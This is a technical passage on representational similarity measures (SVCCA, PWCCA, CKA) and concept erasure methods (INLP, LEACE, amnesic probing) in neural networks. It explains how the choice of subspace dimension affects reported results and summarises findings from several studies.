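1. A singular value decomposition, which here amounts to PCA, splits X into components ordered by variance. The analyst keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance and does the same for Y.
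2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the kept components of X and a weighted sum of those of Y whose values across the n inputs correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁. The search repeats for sums uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until it has produced c correlations, where c is the smaller of the two numbers of kept components.
3. The similarity score is the average, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c) / c.

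Mixing the neurons of a layer through any invertible linear map does not change the result of the CCA step. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because it lets researchers compare layers whose neurons have no natural correspondence.

Each component is a list of n values, one per input, so a layer's components span a subspace of n-dimensional space, rather than of the d-dimensional space used so far. The correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two layers' subspaces. The average of the squared correlations, a common alternative in step 3, is the overlap between these subspaces. Its chance level therefore depends on n, not on the width d.

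The main text of *SVCCA* describes the 99% threshold as a share of the variance, but the appendix applies it to the sum of the singular values, which fall more slowly than the variances. For the long-tailed spectrum of 4,096 components discussed earlier, using the appendix's definition raises the number of components kept from about 3,750 to about 4,020.

Raghu and colleagues included the threshold because CCA cannot distinguish useful directions from noise. They imagine a layer A with 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, with 200 dimensions each. Both contain all of A, but the other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA gives A the same correlations with B as with C. If the noise is weak, a variance threshold removes it from B and leaves C intact. This assumes that weak directions are unimportant, which was not true in the final layer of GPT-2.

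In the same study, Raghu and colleagues ran an early dimension sweep, keeping only the top k SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron layer in an image classifier and measuring accuracy as k grew. With 25 directions, accuracy was nearly as high as with the whole layer. Subsets of neurons chosen at random or by their activity had to be much larger to do as well. Yet the similarity score weights all directions that pass the 99% threshold equally, including any that contribute little to accuracy.

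### What the cutoff does to the score

Equal weighting means that a component with 40% of the variance and one with 0.01% count the same once both have passed the threshold. Suppose two layers share their ten strongest directions exactly and are otherwise unrelated. With 1,000 inputs and k components kept in each layer, the expected mean squared correlation is

(10 + (k − 10)² / 989) / k.

The ten shared directions contribute 1 each. The other k − 10 directions in each layer span a random subspace of the remaining 989 dimensions (1,000 minus one for subtracting the mean and ten for the shared directions), so they match only by chance.

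| k | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers sharing ten directions | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated layers | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same two layers can look identical or mostly unrelated, depending on the cutoff k. They share ten directions, and adding more directions lowers the similarity score up to k = 100. Beyond that, chance matches raise the score again, and by k = 500 the pair gets nearly the same score as two unrelated layers.

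The score is 1 at k = 999 because a weighted sum of k components has k adjustable weights. Once k reaches n − 1, those weights can reproduce any list of n values with a mean of zero, so CCA gives a perfect correlation whatever the layers contain. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank layers at least as wide as the number of inputs. Some convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across the picture) have layers with more neurons than there are training images, so comparing those layers this way would take more inputs than the training set contains. A variance threshold helps only if it brings k far below n.

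### Two ways of weighting directions

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept CCA but changed the average. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting, so the latter were probably noise. Their measure, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives each correlation a weight

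αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

and averages the correlations with these weights. Here hᵢ is the list of values that the i-th canonical direction takes across the inputs, and zⱼ is the list for neuron j. A direction that accounts for more of the neurons' activity receives more weight.

A test of PWCCA used artificial layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, with between 20 and 199 dimensions of shared signal and the rest noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain average fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA changed little. But the noise was deliberately made weaker than the signal, which favours any weighting by size. Strong activity found in only one of the networks would also receive a large weight.

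Morcos and colleagues considered using a significance test to choose how many canonical correlations to average, but decided against it because it was computationally intensive. Their weighting did not always replace the cutoff, since one of their main experiments still used a threshold to remove low-variance noise. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) computes PWCCA without a threshold, so two PWCCA scores may not be comparable.

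Kornblith and colleagues abandoned CCA's indifference to linear maps. They argued that the relative size of directions carries information, since networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large components. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts from the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It then asks how closely the tables from two networks agree. In its linear form,

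CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The contrast with CCA is clearest in terms of components. Let uᵢ be the values of the i-th component of X across the inputs, scaled to unit length, and aᵢ its variance. Let vⱼ and bⱼ be the same for Y. Then

mean squared CCA correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / c,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbⱼ²).

CKA multiplies each match by the variances of both components. A component with 0.01% of the variance adds almost nothing, so the analyst can keep every component instead of choosing k.

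### Matching layers across networks

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. They left out the final output layer, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders for English–German translation, each with twelve sublayers. For this test, they used 75,804 tokens and recorded activations at four points within each sublayer.

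| Measure | Correct matches, convolutional | Correct matches, Transformer (range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA at 99%, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA at 99%, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

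On the convolutional networks, only CKA did well, and most of the CCA measures were close to guessing. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with a few other thresholds, and none revealed the correspondence between layers, so the failure was not due to the choice of 99%. Equal weighting is a likely cause. Differences in layer width may also have contributed, because the chance level of CCA rises with width and could favour the widest layers whatever they contain.

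The Transformer results are much less favourable to CKA. Plain CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. SVCCA was worse than plain CCA at all four, by between 1 and 15 percentage points, so the discarded 1% of the variance must have helped to identify the layers. All Transformer layers had the same width and there were many inputs, which removes two of CCA's difficulties. The evidence for preferring CKA to CCA therefore comes mainly from convolutional networks, and a 99% variance cutoff can make layers harder to identify in a language model.

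### Deleting components until the score changes

Matching layers doesn't show whether a measure responds to the loss of useful information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on the language model BERT, whose layers have 768 dimensions. They deleted the principal components of a layer one after another, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between what was left and the original. They counted a deletion as detectable once this distance exceeded the distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. At each stage, they also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

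Their comparison included the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The results for BERT's last layer follow.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 350 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
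| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe reached 80% accuracy on the full layer. It had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA showed a detectable change. An analyst who relied on CKA could conclude that two layers were as similar as two training runs of the same model, even though one had lost much of its information about sentiment.

PWCCA did better here but had the opposite weakness. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one BERT model was further from layer 7 in another than from any other layer in its own network. In a larger benchmark, Ding and colleagues tested how well each distance ranked layers by their loss of probe accuracy. When they deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When the layers came from different depths and seeds, the correlations on two tasks were 0.88 and 0.91 for CKA, 0.86 and 0.89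 for Procrustes, and 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. No measure did well on the hardest tests, which concerned accuracy on unusual inputs.

### The dimension implicit in a weighting

The deletion test indicates roughly how many directions affect CKA in practice, and the number can be derived. If we compare a layer with a copy that keeps only its top k components, the formula for CKA reduces to

√[(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)].

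CKA uses the squares of the variances, so the largest ones dominate. In the invented spectrum from the discussion of threshold rules (38, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2), deleting the last five components removes 16% of the variance but lowers CKA only to 0.986. Deleting just the sixth component, which carried the entire concept in that example, lowers it to 0.994. The cosine form of the Procrustes measure uses the variances unsquared, and it falls further, to 0.917 and 0.975 respectively.

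The participation ratio turns these weights into a rough count of directions. The count is 10 for CCA, which weights all ten components equally. It is 4.7 for Procrustes and 2.0 for CKA. So a measure without a k still has an implicit dimension. The spectrum of the data determines this dimension, which can differ between layers even if the analyst changes no settings. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in real networks. In a layer of 64 units, the subspace shared between two networks had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

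They also describe a family of measures that connects CCA to CKA. Each component with variance λ receives a weight proportional to λ / (λ + κ), where the analyst sets κ. At κ = 0 all components count equally, as in CCA, and as κ grows the weights approach those of CKA. In between, κ acts as a soft cutoff: components with variance well above κ count almost fully, and those with variance well below it count little. CKA requires no choice of dimension k because its weights are fixed at the large-κ end of this range.

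In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and adjusted it to be as similar as possible to brain recordings from monkeys. When they maximised CKA, the noise acquired the strongest component first, and the score was already high before weaker components appeared. With Procrustes, the weaker components appeared much earlier. On one dataset, the score at which a decoder could recover most of the task information ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so a similarity of 0.9 does not mean the same thing across measures.

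### Current recommendations

CKA's chance level also depends on dimension. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that for unrelated layers it grows roughly in proportion to d/n. If the neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, it is about d/(n + d), which is 0.80 for d = 4,096 neurons and n = 1,000 inputs. The variance of real activations is concentrated in fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower, but greater width alone can still make models appear more alike.

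Their remedy works with any similarity measure. The analyst shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, and recomputes the score many times. The analyst then rescales the scores so that a high percentile of the shuffled scores becomes zero and the maximum stays at 1. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, it should also use the best match from each shuffled run, because deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance.

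Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the claim that networks grow more alike as they get larger, even across text and images. Much of the evidence from global measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. The correction also matters for SVCCA, where the shuffled comparison has to use the same k as the real one. In the example with ten shared directions, it would show that the score of 0.51 at k = 500 is almost entirely due to chance.

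Researchers have not agreed on a best measure. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports results on ReSi, a benchmark of 14 architectures and seven image, text and graph datasets. In its tests of whether similarity scores track differences in the models' predictions, CKA did slightly better than SVCCA in all eight comparisons, but the correlations for both ranged from below zero to only about 0.5. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recommends stating which relations between inputs a measure preserves, because a rise in one score does not mean that every aspect of the geometry has converged.

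The choice between SVCCA and CKA can affect practical conclusions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, and compares unlearned models with a model retrained without those data. The unlearned models looked closer to the retrained model under SVCCA than under CKA, so an evaluator using SVCCA would judge the forgetting more successful. According to the study, CKA has largely superseded SVCCA for comparing independently trained networks.

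*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies SVCCA to language models and gives 99% as an example of the variance cutoff. It replaces the average correlation with a sum of transformed correlations, which gives the strongest ones extra weight. None of the terms is negative, so a plain sum can only grow as a higher cutoff keeps more directions. Two layers with different spectra may therefore have different totals simply because they keep different numbers of directions. Anyone who reports such a score should also give the number of directions kept in each layer, the number of inputs, and the score for shuffled inputs at the same cutoff.

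## Removing gender or language from representations

In concept erasure, an analyst tries to remove all information about one property, such as gender or part of speech, from a model's representations, either to stop later computations from using it or to find out whether they do. Studies have removed from one to more than 700 dimensions, and much of that range comes from how they found the directions rather than from the concepts themselves.

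### One gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for gender in 300-dimensional word embeddings from Google News articles. They took ten pairs such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*, scaled the difference within each pair to unit length, and applied PCA to the ten differences. The first component explained most of their variance. Ten random 300-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so their first component would explain only about 13%.

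They called this component the gender direction. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*, they subtracted the word vector's projection onto the gender direction and rescaled the result to unit length. Their algorithm accepts any k, and they used k = 1 because one component stood out. In separate work, Schmidt had proposed removing one direction for each gender pair.

As with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the high explained variance was measured on a small set of preselected differences. Ordinary words have little content along the gender direction. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with it was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction. The gender direction therefore holds roughly 1% of the squared length of a typical occupation's word vector, and removing it hardly changes the distances between words.

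Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information those distances still held. They selected the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, measured by the original projection on the difference between *he* and *she*. After the removal, they grouped these words into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before the removal. A nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others, was 88.9% accurate, down from 98.3%. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

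The clustering method, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary halfway between their centres, so a linear classifier could have done at least as well on the same words. Removing one dimension had therefore left plenty of linear information about gender, treated here as a concept with two classes. This seemed to show that gender occupies many more dimensions.

### Removing directions until a classifier fails

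Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. The analyst trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and removes the part of every vector that lies along the classifier's weights. The analyst then trains a new classifier on what remains to find the next directions to remove. The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class, so the stopping rule determines the subspace dimension k.

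On GloVe word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the method targets only linear classifiers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came only from removing more directions. Ten rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences, such as *woman* minus *man*, lowered it only to 80.7%. They describe both methods as removing ten directions, but their INLP classifier distinguished male, female and neutral words, so each round could have removed up to three. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of dimensions. In a later experiment on short biographies, they used 300 successive classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional activations.

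### Amnesic probing and its random control

A probe can find a property in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied which grammatical properties BERT relies on by using INLP to remove a property from BERT's final representation and measuring how well the model could still predict words. If accuracy fell, the model might have been using the property, or the removal might have done general damage.

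To separate these explanations, they repeated each test, removing the same number of random directions instead. They counted a property as important only if removing it did more harm than removing the random directions. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
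| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Syntactic dependency | 41 | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

The column for random removal is in effect a dimension sweep. Removing over a hundred random directions barely affects BERT's accuracy, but removing many more makes it collapse. For the coarse parts of speech, targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points and random removal by 4, which is good evidence that the targeted directions matter. For syntactic dependency (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), targeted removal lowered accuracy by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82, because removing 738 directions left little of the activation to represent any property.

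In another control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels after the removal and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except syntactic dependency, where it reached only 73.8%. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to the large number of directions removed.

### Why c − 1 dimensions are enough

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out how many dimensions linear erasure requires. They call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the losses used to train logistic regression and linear support vector machines. Their main theorem is that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

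If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. When the means are equal, that replacement makes the predictor's output constant. Belrose and colleagues show the converse, that if the means differ, some linear predictor can beat a constant guess.

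The number of dimensions follows from the class means. Suppose the concept has c classes, and class j has mean μⱼ and makes up a share pⱼ of the data. If μ is the overall mean, then

p₁(μ₁ − μ) + … + p_c(μ_c − μ) = 0.

Any one of these c differences can therefore be computed from the others, so together they span at most c − 1 dimensions. Removing this span makes all the class means equal. Removing one dimension is enough for a concept with two classes, and removing ten is enough for a concept with eleven, regardless of the network's size.

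The guarantee covers the losses used in training but not every measure of performance. Suppose one class has a coordinate of −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest, and the other class has the same values with opposite signs. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight. Yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. AUROC is 0.81 in this example, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

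Many edits satisfy the theorem, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

W rescales and rotates the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the span of the rescaled differences between class means, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows how LEACE differs from ordinary projection. The first coordinate x₁ and the label z are independent random signs (+1 or −1), and the second coordinate is x₁ + z. An ordinary projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which changes the vector by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with x₁, which also removes z but changes the vector by only 1. Both edits remove one dimension, but LEACE preserves the part of the second coordinate that is unrelated to the label.

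The choice of removal method can matter a great deal in a language model. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that removes the same number of dimensions by ordinary projection and doesn't preserve the mean. Random removal left the loss at 0.69. Reporting k alone would not distinguish LEACE from the older method, although the older method increased the loss more than twice as much.

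### Why the iterative method removes more

The best direction for predicting a concept is usually not the best direction to remove. A good linear classifier takes account of correlations between coordinates. If two classes have means that differ by δ and share a within-class covariance Σ, its weights are proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

INLP removes the direction w, but the class means become equal only if the analyst removes δ.

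For example, let the class means differ by δ = (1, 0), and let both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each class. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.5). After INLP removes this direction, the class means still differ by (0.2, 0.4), which is 45% of the original distance. A second round removes the remaining difference, but it also removes the rest of the two-dimensional space. Removing δ instead would eliminate the difference in means using one dimension and leave the second coordinate intact.

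For erasure between two classes, the direction with the largest covariance is the one to remove. In the earlier partial least squares example, by contrast, the direction with the largest covariance was not the best predictor, so the method needed a second component.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, each classifier can leave part of the difference between the class means, so INLP may need dozens of rounds. With c classes, each round can remove c directions. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The choice of method also affected which layer of BERT seemed to matter most for the property, since INLP did the most damage in layer 6 and LEACE did the most in layer 11.

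*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single mean projection, which removes the difference between class means, for removing gender from word embeddings. The mean projection prevented linear classification about as well as INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less, but INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations.

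Removing one dimension could therefore have been enough in 2016, at least against linear classifiers. The direction computed from ten word pairs differed from the one that separates the thousands of gender-biased words. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender information, so the subspace was incomplete, but a complete one may not need a large k.

Equalising class means within subgroups is a stricter goal, and it can require more than c − 1 dimensions. Even if men and women have the same mean activation across a dataset, male and female nurses may not. For a binary concept such as gender, equalising the means within each of 28 professions can take up to 28 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted this kind of fairness in their experiment on biographies, so they trained each classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

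Two similar experiments measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession correctly. In the first, 300 rounds of INLP reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy at predicting professions from 80.9% to 75.2%. In the second, LEACE, which removes only one dimension here, reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.158 and accuracy from 79.3% to 78.1%. In both cases, the researchers refitted the profession classifier after the removal. The larger removal reduced both the gap and accuracy more, although 300 directions were probably far more than necessary.

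### Amnesic probing with fewer directions

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. With mean projection and LEACE, they removed one direction per class, although for c classes at most c − 1 of these directions are independent. Accuracy without removal was again 94.1%.

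| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | INLP | 779 | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 94.0% | 79.5% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 93.7% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 94.0% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 90.2% | 73.0% |
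| | Mean projection | 12 | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 94.0% | 90.2% |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE passed for all three. Removing 12 to 45 random directions lowers accuracy almost not at all, so even a modest drop from removing a property is informative. The estimated importance of a property is also much smaller at these dimensions. Removing syntactic dependency lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

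The results for fine-grained parts of speech show how k can reverse a conclusion. In the original experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions, and accuracy was 44 points higher after random removal than after targeted removal. In the replication, INLP had to remove 765 directions, and accuracy was 10 points lower after random removal. Accuracy after targeted removal was nearly the same in both experiments, but removing 180 more random directions lowered the control's accuracy so much that the comparison no longer gave evidence that BERT uses the property.

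The comparison for syntactic dependency is also flawed because the control removed more dimensions than INLP did, even though both used 779 directions. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, and removing them deletes everything. Elazar and colleagues obtained the same 4.7% accuracy as the control in another version of their experiment, in which removing 820 directions left no information. INLP kept accuracy at 8.7% in the replication, so its 779 directions must have been partly redundant.

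### Language subspaces in four models

Researchers have since applied erasure to the language of a text. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, reported that models reason better in many languages after language-specific information is removed from their activations. Punglia and colleagues examined this idea in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using the two kinds of language subspace described earlier.

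MEAN-SVD is the mean-based method, and DIFFPCA is the other. For each problem, DIFFPCA subtracts the average activation across all translations and scales each language's remainder to the same length before applying PCA. MEAN-SVD is thus meant to find stable offsets between languages, while DIFFPCA is meant to find changes that recur when a problem is translated.

Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and ten machine translations. They tested the subspaces on MGSM, a set of 250 school-level problems professionally translated into the same eleven languages. They used k values of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at one layer per model, although MEAN-SVD is limited to 10. For comparison, they removed random subspaces and the top principal components of all the activations, computed without language labels.

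DIFFPCA captured far more of the variation between translations in Qwen2.5-7B than random subspaces did. The share it captured on held-out MATH problems also kept rising with k, by almost 9 percentage points when k doubled from 10 to 20. Judged by this curve alone, the language subspace looks successful and a larger k looks better.

### Frozen and retrained classifiers

The next test was whether a linear classifier could still identify the language after the removal. A frozen classifier trains on the original activations and then classifies the edited ones. A retrained classifier trains on edited activations as well, so it can learn to use whatever information remains. Both had perfect accuracy on unedited activations. The table gives the frozen classifier's accuracy at k = 10 and, in the last column, the retrained classifier's lowest accuracy in any test on that model.

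| Model | MEAN-SVD | DIFFPCA | PCA without labels | Random | Retrained, lowest in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.9% |

With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 9%. In three of the four models, the frozen classifier therefore lost most of its ability to identify the language. The retrained classifier lost almost no accuracy at any k, up to 100 removed dimensions. In the random control, the frozen classifier stayed at 100% at every k.

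A study with only a frozen classifier and a random control would probably have reported removing most of the language information. The PCA control, which uses no labels, is also evidence against that interpretation, because in two models it hurt the frozen classifier more than either language subspace did. A frozen classifier can fail simply because the edit shifts the activations away from the ones it was trained on. Punglia and colleagues removed the full projection, including its mean, which makes such a shift more likely.

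The frozen results also don't follow a simple trend. In R1-Distill-7B, accuracy after DIFFPCA removal was 92.5% at k = 10 but 99.5% at k = 100. Removing a few directions can upset a balance that removing more of them restores, as in the earlier example where two ablated components cancelled out. Punglia and colleagues don't establish whether this happened here.

Neither classifier shows how the model itself uses language information. The model's later layers are fixed, like the frozen classifier, but they may rely on different directions. The retrained classifier shows only that a linear method can still find the information.

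### Ten dimensions and eleven languages

These results appear to conflict with the theorem that c − 1 dimensions are enough. The subspaces came from eleven languages, so c − 1 is 10, and MEAN-SVD at k = 10 removes exactly the span of the differences between the eleven average activations. But the retrained classifier still identified the language almost perfectly.

The theorem applies to the data used to compute the class means. Removing the ten dimensions makes the language means equal on the MATH problems used for fitting, but the classifier was trained and tested on MGSM. The two datasets differ in difficulty, style and method of translation, so the language means on MGSM may differ outside those ten dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that INLP assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution.

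Even a small mismatch between the subspace and the difference between languages would be enough to leave the languages distinguishable. Suppose the means of two languages in MGSM are 10 units apart, and the MATH subspace contains 95% of the squared difference. Removing the subspace leaves the means about 2.2 units apart. If the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the remaining difference, a linear classifier can still identify the language correctly almost 99% of the time.

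In Qwen2.5-7B, ten MEAN-SVD dimensions captured 43.1% of the variation between translations on held-out MATH problems, but 29.7% on MGSM. The two tests also differed in the number of problems used for fitting, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole gap.

DIFFPCA allows k up to 100, but its subspace may not include the differences between the means. It ranks directions by how much translations vary along them, and a direction with little variation can still reliably distinguish two languages. A larger k therefore doesn't guarantee erasure, even on the dataset used for fitting.

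The results of Punglia and colleagues are thus compatible with the theorem. A direct test would compute the eleven means from the same MGSM activations that train the classifier and remove their ten-dimensional span. The class means in the training data would then be exactly equal, and the retrained classifier's accuracy should fall to about 9%. A different result would indicate an error in the calculation. The study does show that a language subspace computed from one set of maths problems does not contain all the language information in another.

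### Higher accuracy in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues edited activations in Qwen2.5-7B and had it answer the MGSM problems. Following the design of Zhao and colleagues, they reduced the language component in the middle layers and amplified it in the upper ones. They tested 37 configurations, varying the type and dimension of the subspace and the type and strength of the edit. They measured how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the question, and how often it was both.

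| Setting | Correct | Requested language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| MEAN-SVD, k = 10, half the reference strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| MEAN-SVD, k = 1, reference strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The configuration with the highest accuracy gained 3 percentage points, but nearly a fifth of its responses were not in the requested language. Its combined score was almost 9 points lower than with no edit. Twelve of the 37 configurations raised accuracy, but only three raised the combined score.

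Removing a single dimension gave the best combined score. The two edited settings in the table differ in both strength and k, so they do not isolate the effect of k. The 1.6-point improvement was also measured on the same problems used to choose the best of 37 configurations, and Punglia and colleagues say it needs confirmation on new data.

Some of the gains in accuracy may occur simply because the model switches to a language that needs fewer tokens, which gives it room to finish its answer. Responses had a limit of 512 tokens, and without any edit, 79% of those in Telugu reached it. In more than a quarter of the combinations of configuration and language, the edit changed the share of cut-off responses by over 5 percentage points.

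None of this refutes Zhao and colleagues, who tuned the strength of the edit separately for each language and reported gains in both accuracy and use of the requested language for Qwen2.5-7B. But similar gains in accuracy are possible without editing activations. Punglia and colleagues kept the question in its original language and replaced the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while its use of the requested language fell by 95 points.

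An explicit instruction can largely prevent this switch. In GLM-Z1-9B, English examples reduced the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language from 70% to 15% in one run and from 74% to 15% in another. When the prompt also asked for the answer in the original language, the share was 72% in both runs.

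## Swapping activations inside a subspace

Removing a subspace tests whether a network needs the information inside it, while patching tests whether the subspace holds one specific variable of the computation. If it does, replacing an activation's projection onto the subspace with the projection from another input should change that variable and leave everything else unchanged. The most widely used patching method trains its subspace to pass this test, so a good score is partly a result of the training, and a larger dimension k gives the training more directions to use.

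### Learning a subspace from its effect

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The analyst starts with a simple algorithm that might describe how the network solves a task. In the paper's main example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the network must output whether the pairs have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). A natural algorithm computes L, whether the objects in the left pair are equal, and R, whether the objects in the right pair are equal, and then compares L and R. DAS looks for k directions in a layer such that the projection of the layer's activations onto them plays the role of L.

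Training uses many combinations of a base input A and a source input B. The analyst runs the algorithm on A with the value of L taken from B, which gives a predicted answer y*. For example, if both pairs in A are equal, the answer for A is yes. If the left pair in B is unequal, then y* is no. DAS patches the network in the same way and minimises

Σ CE( f(h_A + VVᵀ(h_B − h_A)), y* ),

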